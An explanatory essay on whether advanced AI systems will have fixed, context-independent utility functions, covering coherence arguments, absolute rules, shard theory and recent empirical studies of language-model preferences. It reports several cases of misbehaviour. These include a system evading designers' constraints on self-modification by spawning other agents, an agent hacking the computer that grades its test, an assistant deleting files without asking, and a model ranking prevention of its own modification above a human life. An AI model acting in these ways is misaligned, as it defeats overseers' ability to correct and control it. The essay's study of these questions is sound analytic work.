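The usual argument that advanced AI systems will have a fixed utility function is that agents without one waste things they value. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known defence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

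### The coherence argument

Bales reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not accept such trades.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy all four axioms.
4. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility.
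5. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Step 4 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which nobody disputes. The first two steps are claims about trades and machines, and either could be false. The argument also needs a sixth step to reach the context-independent agent described above, namely that the system's utility function depends on things like money and lives but not on the menu of options, the agent's role or its own acts. Without that step, the conclusion is consistent with any behaviour, including that of Shah's twitching robot.

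Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend with a money pump. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so keeps paying for taxis from one city to the next.

Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox to show how someone who violates the independence axiom can lose money. Suppose a woman prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone will toss a coin, and on heads she gets nothing. On tails, she gets the sure million if a switch is set to A, or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives her a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin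 lands on tails, A now gives her a sure million, so she pays another penny to move it back, and ends up two pennies poorer with the switch where it started.

She could avoid the second payment by keeping to her plan after the toss, as Edward McClennen recommends. She could also refuse to pay the first penny because she foresees that she would switch back. She therefore makes both payments only if she plans badly as well as violating the axiom.

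An agent can also incur losses without anyone exploiting it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more people and had $900,000 left over by doing the reverse. To avoid all such losses, he has to act as if he put a single price on a life, such as $500,000, and fund whatever saves lives for less than that, though he doesn't need to have any price in mind. Large projects and a limited budget complicate the rule a little.

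Robert's case is good evidence that an agent wastes resources if it pursues a single goal at inconsistent rates. But the example assumes he has a single goal, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI system would have one.

### Absolute rules

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent might refuse to accept any risk of death, however small, for a little money. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of death, and the same to remove a 1 per cent risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys some safety. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" and takes the argument from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps.

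It also isn't clear that anyone could get rich from such an agent. Suppose a stranger offers to prevent an infinite amount of suffering for £100. An agent that gives infinite weight to this suffering still has to consider whether the stranger is lying and whether the £100 would prevent more suffering elsewhere.

Bales thinks continuity is a reasonable simplifying assumption for some purposes, but it excludes absolute rules, which developers may want AI systems to have. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes training systems never to do certain things, such as killing people, whatever the benefits. Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that flawed goals make a system want to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-million chance that killing them is really what we would want. If we then learn that the system wants to kill them, the first explanation is 10,000 times as likely as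 the second.

If such a rule has infinite weight, the system can never drive a car, because any journey might kill someone. Barrington therefore has it estimate the expected number of killings, round that number, and use ordinary expected value to choose between acts that come out equal. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, some examples look like this:

| Risk | Expected killings | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
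| One in ten million of killing one person | 0.0000001 | 0 |
| 1% of killing one person | 0.01 | 0 |
| 30% of killing one person | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One in a million of killing a billion people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The system may take the first two risks for a good enough reason, but it won't take the others if it has an option whose risk rounds to 0.

Rounding makes the rule usable but violates independence. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill Amber but save many other people. If it is empty, firing will only frighten her. Ronnie wouldn't fire if he knew the first chamber was loaded, because that would be killing, or if he knew it was empty, because that would frighten Amber for nothing. But when he doesn't know, the 1 per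 cent risk of killing rounds to 0 and the chance of saving many people outweighs the fright, so he fires.

Like some people with Allais preferences, Ronnie might pay to avoid information, because he would let the others die if he knew which chamber was loaded. That is a flaw, but developers might accept it to get a system that refuses to commit mass murder. Barrington argues that absolutist systems would face no pressure from their environment to become maximisers.

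### The egg and the wedding album

Completeness does have a money pump, but an agent can escape it without completing its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), discusses one that Ruth Chang suggested. It needs three options. For example, A could be a Fabergé egg and a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between the album and the egg, and a dollar isn't enough to settle the matter. It then faces two choices:

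1. Keep A, or give it up and go on to the second choice.
2. Take B or A−.

The agent may give up A and then take A−, losing a dollar and gaining nothing, just as the woman swapped her mug for $5 and then the $5 for a chipped mug.

The agent's preferences allow this but don't require it. Thornley suggests a rule that the agent never choose an option it ranks below something it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent would have to take the album after giving up A. The rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, and much the same rule would have stopped the woman from taking the chipped mug.

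Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the second choice were between the album and an old photograph, and the agent preferred the album. If the rule excluded the album because the agent ranked it below A, the agent would have to take the photograph. But by transitivity the photograph would also rank below A, so the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

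Thornley's larger claim is that no theorem establishes step 1 of the coherence argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and neither is Savage's. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails will pay $1.30 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1, whatever they want the money for. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument for expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they may not apply to an agent with preferential gaps either.

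According to an answer to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), Thornley's arguments are "not quite right in a few ways", but none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must be an expected-utility maximiser in any non-trivial sense.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if "preference" means only a disposition to choose. The example gives this view some support, because once the agent has given up A, it always takes the album over A−, just as if it ranked the album higher. Someone who saw only this series of trades could describe the agent with a complete ranking. But on another day the agent might keep A when it could have had the album, and the observer would need a different ranking. So the agent can look like a maximiser within each series of trades even if no single ranking explains them all.

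Developers may also want to leave some gaps in an agent's preferences. For instance, an agent with preferences only between histories of the same length would have no reason to give anything up to delay its own shutdown.

### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

Step 2 relies on the effort that developers will put into making AI systems competent. People will work to improve them, companies will keep the versions that perform best, and AI systems will help train their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should also make systems less exploitable.

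Bales accepts that there will be some such pressure but doubts that it leads to complete immunity. An agent loses nothing to a money pump until an exploiter operates it, which requires knowing about the faulty preference, wanting to take advantage of it and being able to offer the right trades. If the preference concerns a rare mineral, the exploiter needs some of the mineral. A determined exploiter also has easier methods, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from any of them.

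Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about the stock market. Checking every preference against every other quickly becomes impossible, since thirty yes-or-no facts about the world are enough to describe over a billion situations. The system could use a coarser description, but it would miss details that matter.

Another drawback arises when one AI system trains the next. Suppose the first prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could train a successor that drops the last preference and ranks A above C. But this successor would give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the first system prefers C. So an agent with circular preferences may have a reason not to build a consistent successor.

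Bales also points to successful institutions that are exploitable in principle. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank their options X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet people don't seem to routinely extract money from boards by exploiting such cycles. One likely reason is that a board can refuse to reopen a question it has settled. Simple protections like this may remove most of the danger without removing the circular preferences.

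Greater intelligence could even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A person who cares about fairness, novelty and other people's opinions has many more preferences to keep consistent than an animal that distinguishes only a few kinds of food.

Bales therefore replaces step 2 with the weaker claim that competitive pressure will push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that a very capable system's remaining mistakes might be too subtle for us to notice, so it would look consistent to us.

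That reply works best for cases like Robert's hospital, where waste happens without an exploiter and anyone who compares the budgets can see it. It is less convincing for preferential gaps and absolute rules, because these aren't mistakes, and a cleverer system would remove them only if it had some reason to want them gone.

### Likely and unlikely utility functions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answers Shah that consistency could make some behaviour more likely even if it doesn't exclude any. She accepts that some utility function fits a robot that only twitches. But an AI system that starts out caring about money or clicks, and then becomes more consistent, will probably end up pursuing money or clicks more efficiently, and is very unlikely to end up wanting one exact series of twitches.

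Grace also argues that an observer's ability to find a fitting utility function doesn't make an agent consistent. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership:

| Step | What the assistant agrees to | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic membership | $5 |
| 2 | Upgrade that adds morning classes | $7 |
| 3 | Discount for using the gym only in the evening | $6 |

The owner now pays a dollar more than the basic price for a membership that works only in the evening. Suppose the assistant actually wants to get its owner a good membership and to save money, but weighs the two differently each time. It then has a reason to change, even though we could say that it wanted exactly this series of deals, or fit some other utility function to its choices.

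This requires preferences that exist apart from behaviour, which is a strange idea if preferences are only dispositions to choose. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees. An AI system could likewise contain parts with conflicting preferences, and its behaviour would change if the conflict ended.

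A system could become more consistent because it reforms itself, because its developers or training reform it, or because consistent systems outcompete the others. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although computers have learned other skills much faster than we evolved them. AI Impacts adds that some systems may have no preferences that their own choices could frustrate, and the argument wouldn't apply to them.

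Grace also describes a case that is important for context-dependent values, in which a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She says the creature faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because caring what day it is doesn't make it inconsistent.

Whether the creature loses anything depends on how it plans. Suppose a trader offers eleven blue balls for its red one on Monday and will sell the red one back for fourteen on Tuesday. If the creature always judges by the current day's values, it accepts both offers and loses three blue balls a week. If it has one fixed utility function that values owning a red ball more on Tuesdays, it keeps the ball on Monday. The two creatures would pay the same prices on any given day, but only the first would gain by changing.

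An AI system with context-dependent values might still face pressure from its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you will probably want a different system.

### Caring about actions

An agent's utility function can also cover its own actions. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* gives the example of two automated traders. The first cares only about profit. The second gets a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would act legally, and for making no trade whenever the first would break the law. It gets 0 for anything else. The second trader maximises a fixed utility function over histories, so it is as safe from money pumps as the first, but it won't break the law to make money.

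An agent can also be very good at one task without having goals outside it. The best chess programs play far better than any person, but they consider only legal moves, so they never try to hack an opponent's computer.

So we can't use the coherence argument to predict whether to expect a ruthless trader or a law-abiding one. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah likewise observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't very interesting if outcomes are whole histories of the universe. It can be more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, but snapshots leave out some of what we care about.

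A ruthless agent is easier to train than a constrained one, because a firm knows each evening how much money it made but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer could train a ruthless trader first, then train a second system to imitate it except when it breaks a rule. That might double the cost, and it wouldn't help if the first system were powerful enough to cause a disaster. But most customers would rather not give their bank details to an agent that will do anything for money. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* predicts that the leading companies will prefer constrained agents as long as they care about ordinary uses and public trust. A race to build the most powerful system could change that.

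Omohundro doubts that constraints on a capable system would last. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a system whose designers try to stop it from improving itself by making it feel sick whenever it thinks about changing its own code. The system might look for ways around the nausea, such as building other agents to run the improved code, or adding a new layer of software on top of the old one and changing only that.

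But Omohundro's system still wants the improvement and only dislikes the act. People resent some rules, such as having to ask for permission, but would keep others even if they could drop them, such as being kind to a partner. A system with the second kind of rule wouldn't look for a way around it. Nobody knows how to check whether training has produced this kind of rule, because a capable system might behave the same way in tests with either kind.

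### Values that situations activate

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed as an account of human values, suggests that training produces context-dependent values. On this theory, learning begins with simple responses to particular situations rather than with a goal, and reward strengthens whichever responses came just before it.

The discussion thread *ricraz's Shortform* describes a baby that has learned to grab juice when it sees some. One day the baby happens to turn round, sees juice behind it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many such episodes, the baby turns round whenever it believes there is juice behind it. It now has something like a desire for juice, built from responses to situations and tied to its beliefs about the world.

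A "shard" is a value of this kind, which some situations activate more strongly than others. We can write a simple version as:

u(x, c) = a₁(c)·v₁(x) + a₂(c)·v₂(x) + …

Here vᵢ(x) is how well option x does by one value, and aᵢ(c) is how strongly context c activates that value. Suppose a coding assistant has learned to care about finishing quickly and about asking before it deletes files. Deleting without asking scores 1 for speed and 0 for asking. Asking first scores 0.7 and 1. Speed always has a weight of 1, but the weight of asking depends on how much the situation resembles those in training:

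| Situation | Weight of asking | Delete at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much like training | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The assistant asks in the first situation and deletes the files in the second, although it cares about the same two things in both.

Good performance in training doesn't show whether a system has a fixed goal or a set of context-dependent responses. Suppose we reward two agents for travelling from A to D, and the best route goes through B and C. One agent always wants to reach D. The other wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They take the same route and earn the same reward. If a flood then closes B, the first agent looks for a detour, while the second may do almost anything.

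Varied training would tend to favour agents that plan towards a goal over agents that learn a separate response to each situation. If twenty roads can each be open or closed, there are over a million possible maps. That is far too many for an agent to learn a separate response to each, but an agent with one goal and the ability to plan can handle them all. However, this training favours a stable goal only within each task. If every task has a different destination, the best agent goes wherever it is told, so its destination still depends on context.

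### Counting functions

Another argument for context-dependence is that there are far more context-dependent utility functions than context-independent ones. With four outcomes and three contexts, only 1 in 576 combinations of rankings has the same ranking in every context. With N possible rankings and k contexts, the fraction is 1 in N^(k−1), which shrinks quickly as contexts are added. The argument is that, because training starts from a network with random settings, a trained system will almost certainly have context-dependent values.

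This would follow if training picked a function at random, but training favours some functions over others. For example, there are 100 ways to choose two digits, and their sum is always between 0 and 18. There are 19¹⁰⁰ functions that assign a number from 0 to 18 to each pair, and only one of them is addition. Even if we train a network on 90 of the pairs, there are still about six trillion ways to fill in the other ten. Networks often fill such gaps correctly, because a regular pattern can be easier to learn than a long list of exceptions.

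A more technical version of the argument is that, among all systems that change over time, those that optimise one fixed quantity have measure zero, meaning that a random choice would almost never produce one. The same reply applies, because developers don't choose AI systems at random. Clockmakers build working clocks even though a random arrangement of parts would almost never produce one.

Counting does show that context-independence needs an explanation. Something during or after training has to make a system's rankings match across contexts. One possible cause is simplicity, since one goal with a good model of the world can take less information to describe than a separate goal for every situation. Another is the need to divide one budget among many tasks, as in Robert's hospital. But developers also train systems to follow different instructions from different users, which rewards the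 systems for changing what they pursue.

### Would context-dependent values last?

An AI agent could do harm well outside a task even if its goal applies only to that task. For example, an agent told to get the highest possible score on a test might try to break into the computer that marks it. People sometimes argue that AI agents can't have fixed, dangerous goals, because we haven't seen one pursue a large harmful plan. Even if they are right, an agent could still do this kind of harm.

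Context-dependent goals may also lead to similar behaviour, because the same resources help with most of them. Suppose a system gets a new goal for each of a thousand tasks, and extra computing power would help with 900 of them. It could then have a reason to take computing power 900 times, each time for a different goal. Long plans would be harder for such a system, because each new goal might make it abandon or undo its work on the last one.

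A system that can modify itself might remove its own context-dependence. Suppose it makes 100 paperclips on days when it values only paperclips, and 100 cakes on days when it values only cakes. If the two alternate for ten days, it will make 500 of each. If it judges the whole future by its current values, then on a paperclip day it would rather make those values permanent and produce 1,000 paperclips. On a cake day, it would rather make its cake values permanent. Such a system has a strong incentive to become consistent, but its final values depend on which day it can first modify itself.

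The system might instead care about the way its values change. A lawyer who defends one client this week and prosecutes someone else next week doesn't try to make herself a permanent defender during the first week. She thinks each role deserves her full effort, and she would object to being given the same loyalties in every case. A system trained to fill many roles could turn out like the lawyer or like the maker of paperclips and cakes, and neither would have a reason to become like the other to avoid money pumps.

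## Do current language models have context-independent values?

We need evidence as well as argument to determine whether training gives an AI system one ranking of outcomes or many. With existing language models, researchers can present the same choice thousands of times, change one thing about the context, and see whether the answer changes. A large study in early 2025 found that models choose consistently, and that more capable models are more consistent. Three papers from June 2026 each found a limit to this consistency.

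### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected brief descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others were about the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They presented the model with two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. To "prefer" an outcome here need only mean being disposed to choose it.

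The paper gives results for 23 models, though its appendix lists 33. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and many sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked ten times, and also swapped the two options to cancel out any habit of answering "A". They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model that developers fit to annotators' judgements. It assumes that each outcome's utility varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

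P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean utility of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, so the model should pick the kayak about three times in four. If the kayak's standard deviation were 3, the probability would fall to 0.62.

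With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, mostly ones whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had come up least often, and fitted the utilities again.

This procedure treats inconsistent choices as noise, so it produces utilities for any set of answers. Researchers therefore need to test whether the utilities predict choices that were left out of the fit.

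### Coherence and scale

The utilities predicted these choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of three pairwise choices are cycles.

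More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The paper concludes that value systems have emerged in these models. The answers are far from random, but a forced choice hides preferential gaps, because a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes may be indifferent between them or may have no ranking of them.

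One of the paper's own findings fits badly with a fixed utility function. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums later, and its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value is divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. The hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models. If the multiplier is 0.2 per month, an agent prefers $1,100 in 13 months (worth about $306 now) to $1,000 in 12 months (about $294). But if it still measures delays from the moment of choice a year later, it prefers the $1,000, because $1,100 in a month's time is worth only about $917. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about delays from the present, so we don't know whether the models would switch.

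"Utility Engineering" tested whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, changed the labels "A" and "B", and put the choice after long, unrelated software code. The utilities stayed much the same. But none of these changes gave the models a reason to choose differently, as a new role or task might.

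### The same choice in a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told models they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two options for the piece. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The models could reason for several hundred words before answering, but the same broad patterns appeared when they had to answer immediately.

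The five models made over 1.2 million decisions. In about half, they compared countries, for example by judging which has better vibes or is more democratic. In the rest, they compared 50 outcomes in six areas: human life, money, animals, world events, AI systems gaining resources, and the model's own shutdown or modification.

The broad ranking of the 50 outcomes barely depended on the task. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the correlation would still be 0.96 if every outcome moved four places up or down. Trhlik and colleagues found that 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of contexts by more than chance would explain.

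| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Average change in rank | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.7 places | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 1.5 places | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 3.0 places | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.9 places | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.6 places | 3.68× |

Preferences about world events changed least between contexts, probably because outcomes such as nuclear war look bad in almost any kind of writing. Preferences about animals and human life changed most. Some of the changes affected questions that safety researchers ask. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing its own modification above preventing the death of one person from a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog, and for none in the other three contexts.

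The researchers compared the effect of changing the task with ordinary noise in Llama 3.3 70B's country rankings. Changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the prompt and 5 per cent for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Chance alone would produce a difference in about 5 per cent of tests.

On subjective questions about countries, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more in the neutral version than they did on average across contexts, and favoured the Global South more when writing a video blog. The neutral version is therefore another context rather than an average of the others, so a bare question doesn't reveal a model's context-free ranking.

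### What is a life worth?

Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is about exchange rates. They asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For example, suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. Then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3.

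Small changes in the fitted utilities greatly affect such rates. If b for Japan rose from 2.3 to 3.3, the rate would rise from 10 American lives to 27. The logarithm also implies that saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds only as much utility as saving two people instead of one, which isn't how a hospital administrator who wanted to save as many lives as possible would value them.

Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates differently. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median, averaged over the models, was 2.47. So if one outcome is worth twice as much as another in the context where the ratio is smallest, it is typically worth about five times as much where the ratio is largest. Between two contexts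 picked at random, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55. The exchange rate between money and human life changed by a factor of about 1.9.

Part of this is noise, since the largest and smallest of five imprecise estimates would differ even if the true rate never changed. A ratio of utilities also gives the number of lives in one country that equal one life in another only if utility is proportional to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues' curves suggest it isn't, so the factor of 2.47 can't be applied directly to the ten American lives. But both measures depend on small differences in utility, which are the part of the ranking that changes with the task.

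### Seven steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the bare question but made the outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it doesn't, and it also prefers the improved A to the original A, its preferences are circular.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, such as a recession, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variations of each. Each outcome and its variations formed a set of seven steps ordered from worst to best, for example from the deepest recession to the mildest. GPT-5.5 checked that the order was clear, and 100 of the 146 sets passed. The researchers then asked each tested model to compare every step with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

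Suppose a model chooses the seven versions of the recession over some unrelated outcome 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90 per cent of the time. It fails the test, because the fifth step did worse than the fourth. The monotonicity score is the percentage of such series that never fall:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
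| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Working through the question in writing before answering ("reasoning") helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot but made GLM-4.5 worse. Mistral Small, tested only with reasoning, scored 59.8 per cent. Two small models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0 and 58.2 per cent.

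The models could tell which steps were better. GPT-5.4 without reasoning picked the better of two steps in the same series 99 per cent of the time when it compared them directly, but it was much less consistent when it compared each step with something unrelated.

The test is very strict, since one small dip is enough to fail. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing each of two neighbouring steps is 50 per cent. With 20 independent answers for each step, the better step will score lower than the worse one about 44 per cent of the time by luck. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models to give their most probable answer. They also found that a curve that only rises or only falls accounts for about 93 per cent of the variation in the average series, so most failures are departures from a clear trend.

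The test is too lenient in another way, because a model that never chose the recession would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its average results were nearly flat. A separate statistical test found a rising trend in only 58 per cent of its series with reasoning, compared with an average of 77 per cent across all the models. Reasoning also made rising trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of their improvement may therefore come from ignoring the steps more often rather than ordering them better.

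### Preferred outcomes as rewards

An agent that wants an outcome should act to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among political policies and among numbers of people or animals saved. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, so the models looked as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues would expect. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three language models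 compared the two entries without knowing which version had produced each.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome as the reward | Low-ranked outcome as the reward | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No reward | 40.5% |

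The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't lead to better work than no reward.

This doesn't by itself show that the models don't care about the outcomes. An agent that valued saving lives, and could improve its essay without giving anything up, would do its best for either reward, because even the low-ranked one often saves someone. But the effort instruction improved the work, so the models weren't doing their best without it. Perhaps they also learned from the instruction what the judges wanted, such as longer answers, and may have been unable to improve without that information. Or they may have treated the sponsor as fictional.

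The models wrote worse when the rewards were harmful, which suggests that they did take some notice of what would happen if they won. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing could be a mild form of refusal.

Models' stated preferences predict some of their other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier 2026 study by Katarina Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

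### What each study changed

These findings don't contradict one another, because each study changed something that the others kept the same.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The bare question | Which outcomes the model compares |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The pairs of outcomes | The task around the choice |
| Ajayi and colleagues | The bare question and the unrelated outcome | How good or bad one outcome is |
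| Zhou and Ackerman | The writing task | Whether the reward ranks high or low |

Mazeika and colleagues gave the models no task, so a model with a different ranking for every task could still score perfectly in their study. Each ranking would be transitive, and a utility function would fit it exactly. In terms of u(x, c), they measured how u varies with x at one value of c, and Trhlik and colleagues varied c.

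Ajayi and colleagues also looked for a kind of cycle, and their results differ from a cycle rate below 1 per cent partly because of the models and the strictness of the test, and partly because of the outcomes being compared. Two outcomes picked at random from a ranking of 500 are within five places of each other only about 2 per cent of the time, so a random set of three mostly contains easy choices, such as between a kayak and an asteroid strike. Neighbouring steps of a series are much closer together, so small errors are more likely to reverse the preference between them.

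The fourth study is about whether a model's ranking guides what it does. Coherent answers are evidence that the model has a ranking, but showing that it acts on the ranking takes other evidence. A film critic, for example, can rank a hundred films consistently without making even a small effort to see any of them.

### Does capability help?

The claim that coherence rises with capability has less support than the claim that models have some coherence. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle size had the highest monotonicity score both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones makes the small models more consistent, but they didn't test this.

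Trhlik and colleagues report that sensitivity to the task seems to increase with capability, since Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest significant changes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models with the most. Their figures make this doubtful. On average, outcomes moved slightly further in Llama's rankings than in Claude's (2.7 places against 2.6), and Llama probably had fewer significant changes because its answers were noisier. Claude's exchange rates did shift more, but five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend.

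Developers have released stronger models since these studies. Trhlik and colleagues cite one early result from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who was asking and how. That test covered a narrow set of questions about the model's welfare. It provides no evidence that the effect of context disappears in stronger models, but it also doesn't show whether the effect is shrinking.

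### Positions, anchors and frames

The order of the options can affect a model's choice, much as a decoy affects a person's. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They argue that models express indifference this way when forced to choose, and found that utilities fitted the answers much better when they counted these choices as ties.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) supports this reading. It compares models' choices before and after the options swap places. In 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every respect, models never chose the same position both times. They did so 14 per cent of the time when each option had some advantage, and 42 per cent of the time when the two had equal value. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the 42 per cent figure doesn't require a preference for one position.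 The models were most easily swayed when the options were nearly equal in value, as people are when choosing between two beers.

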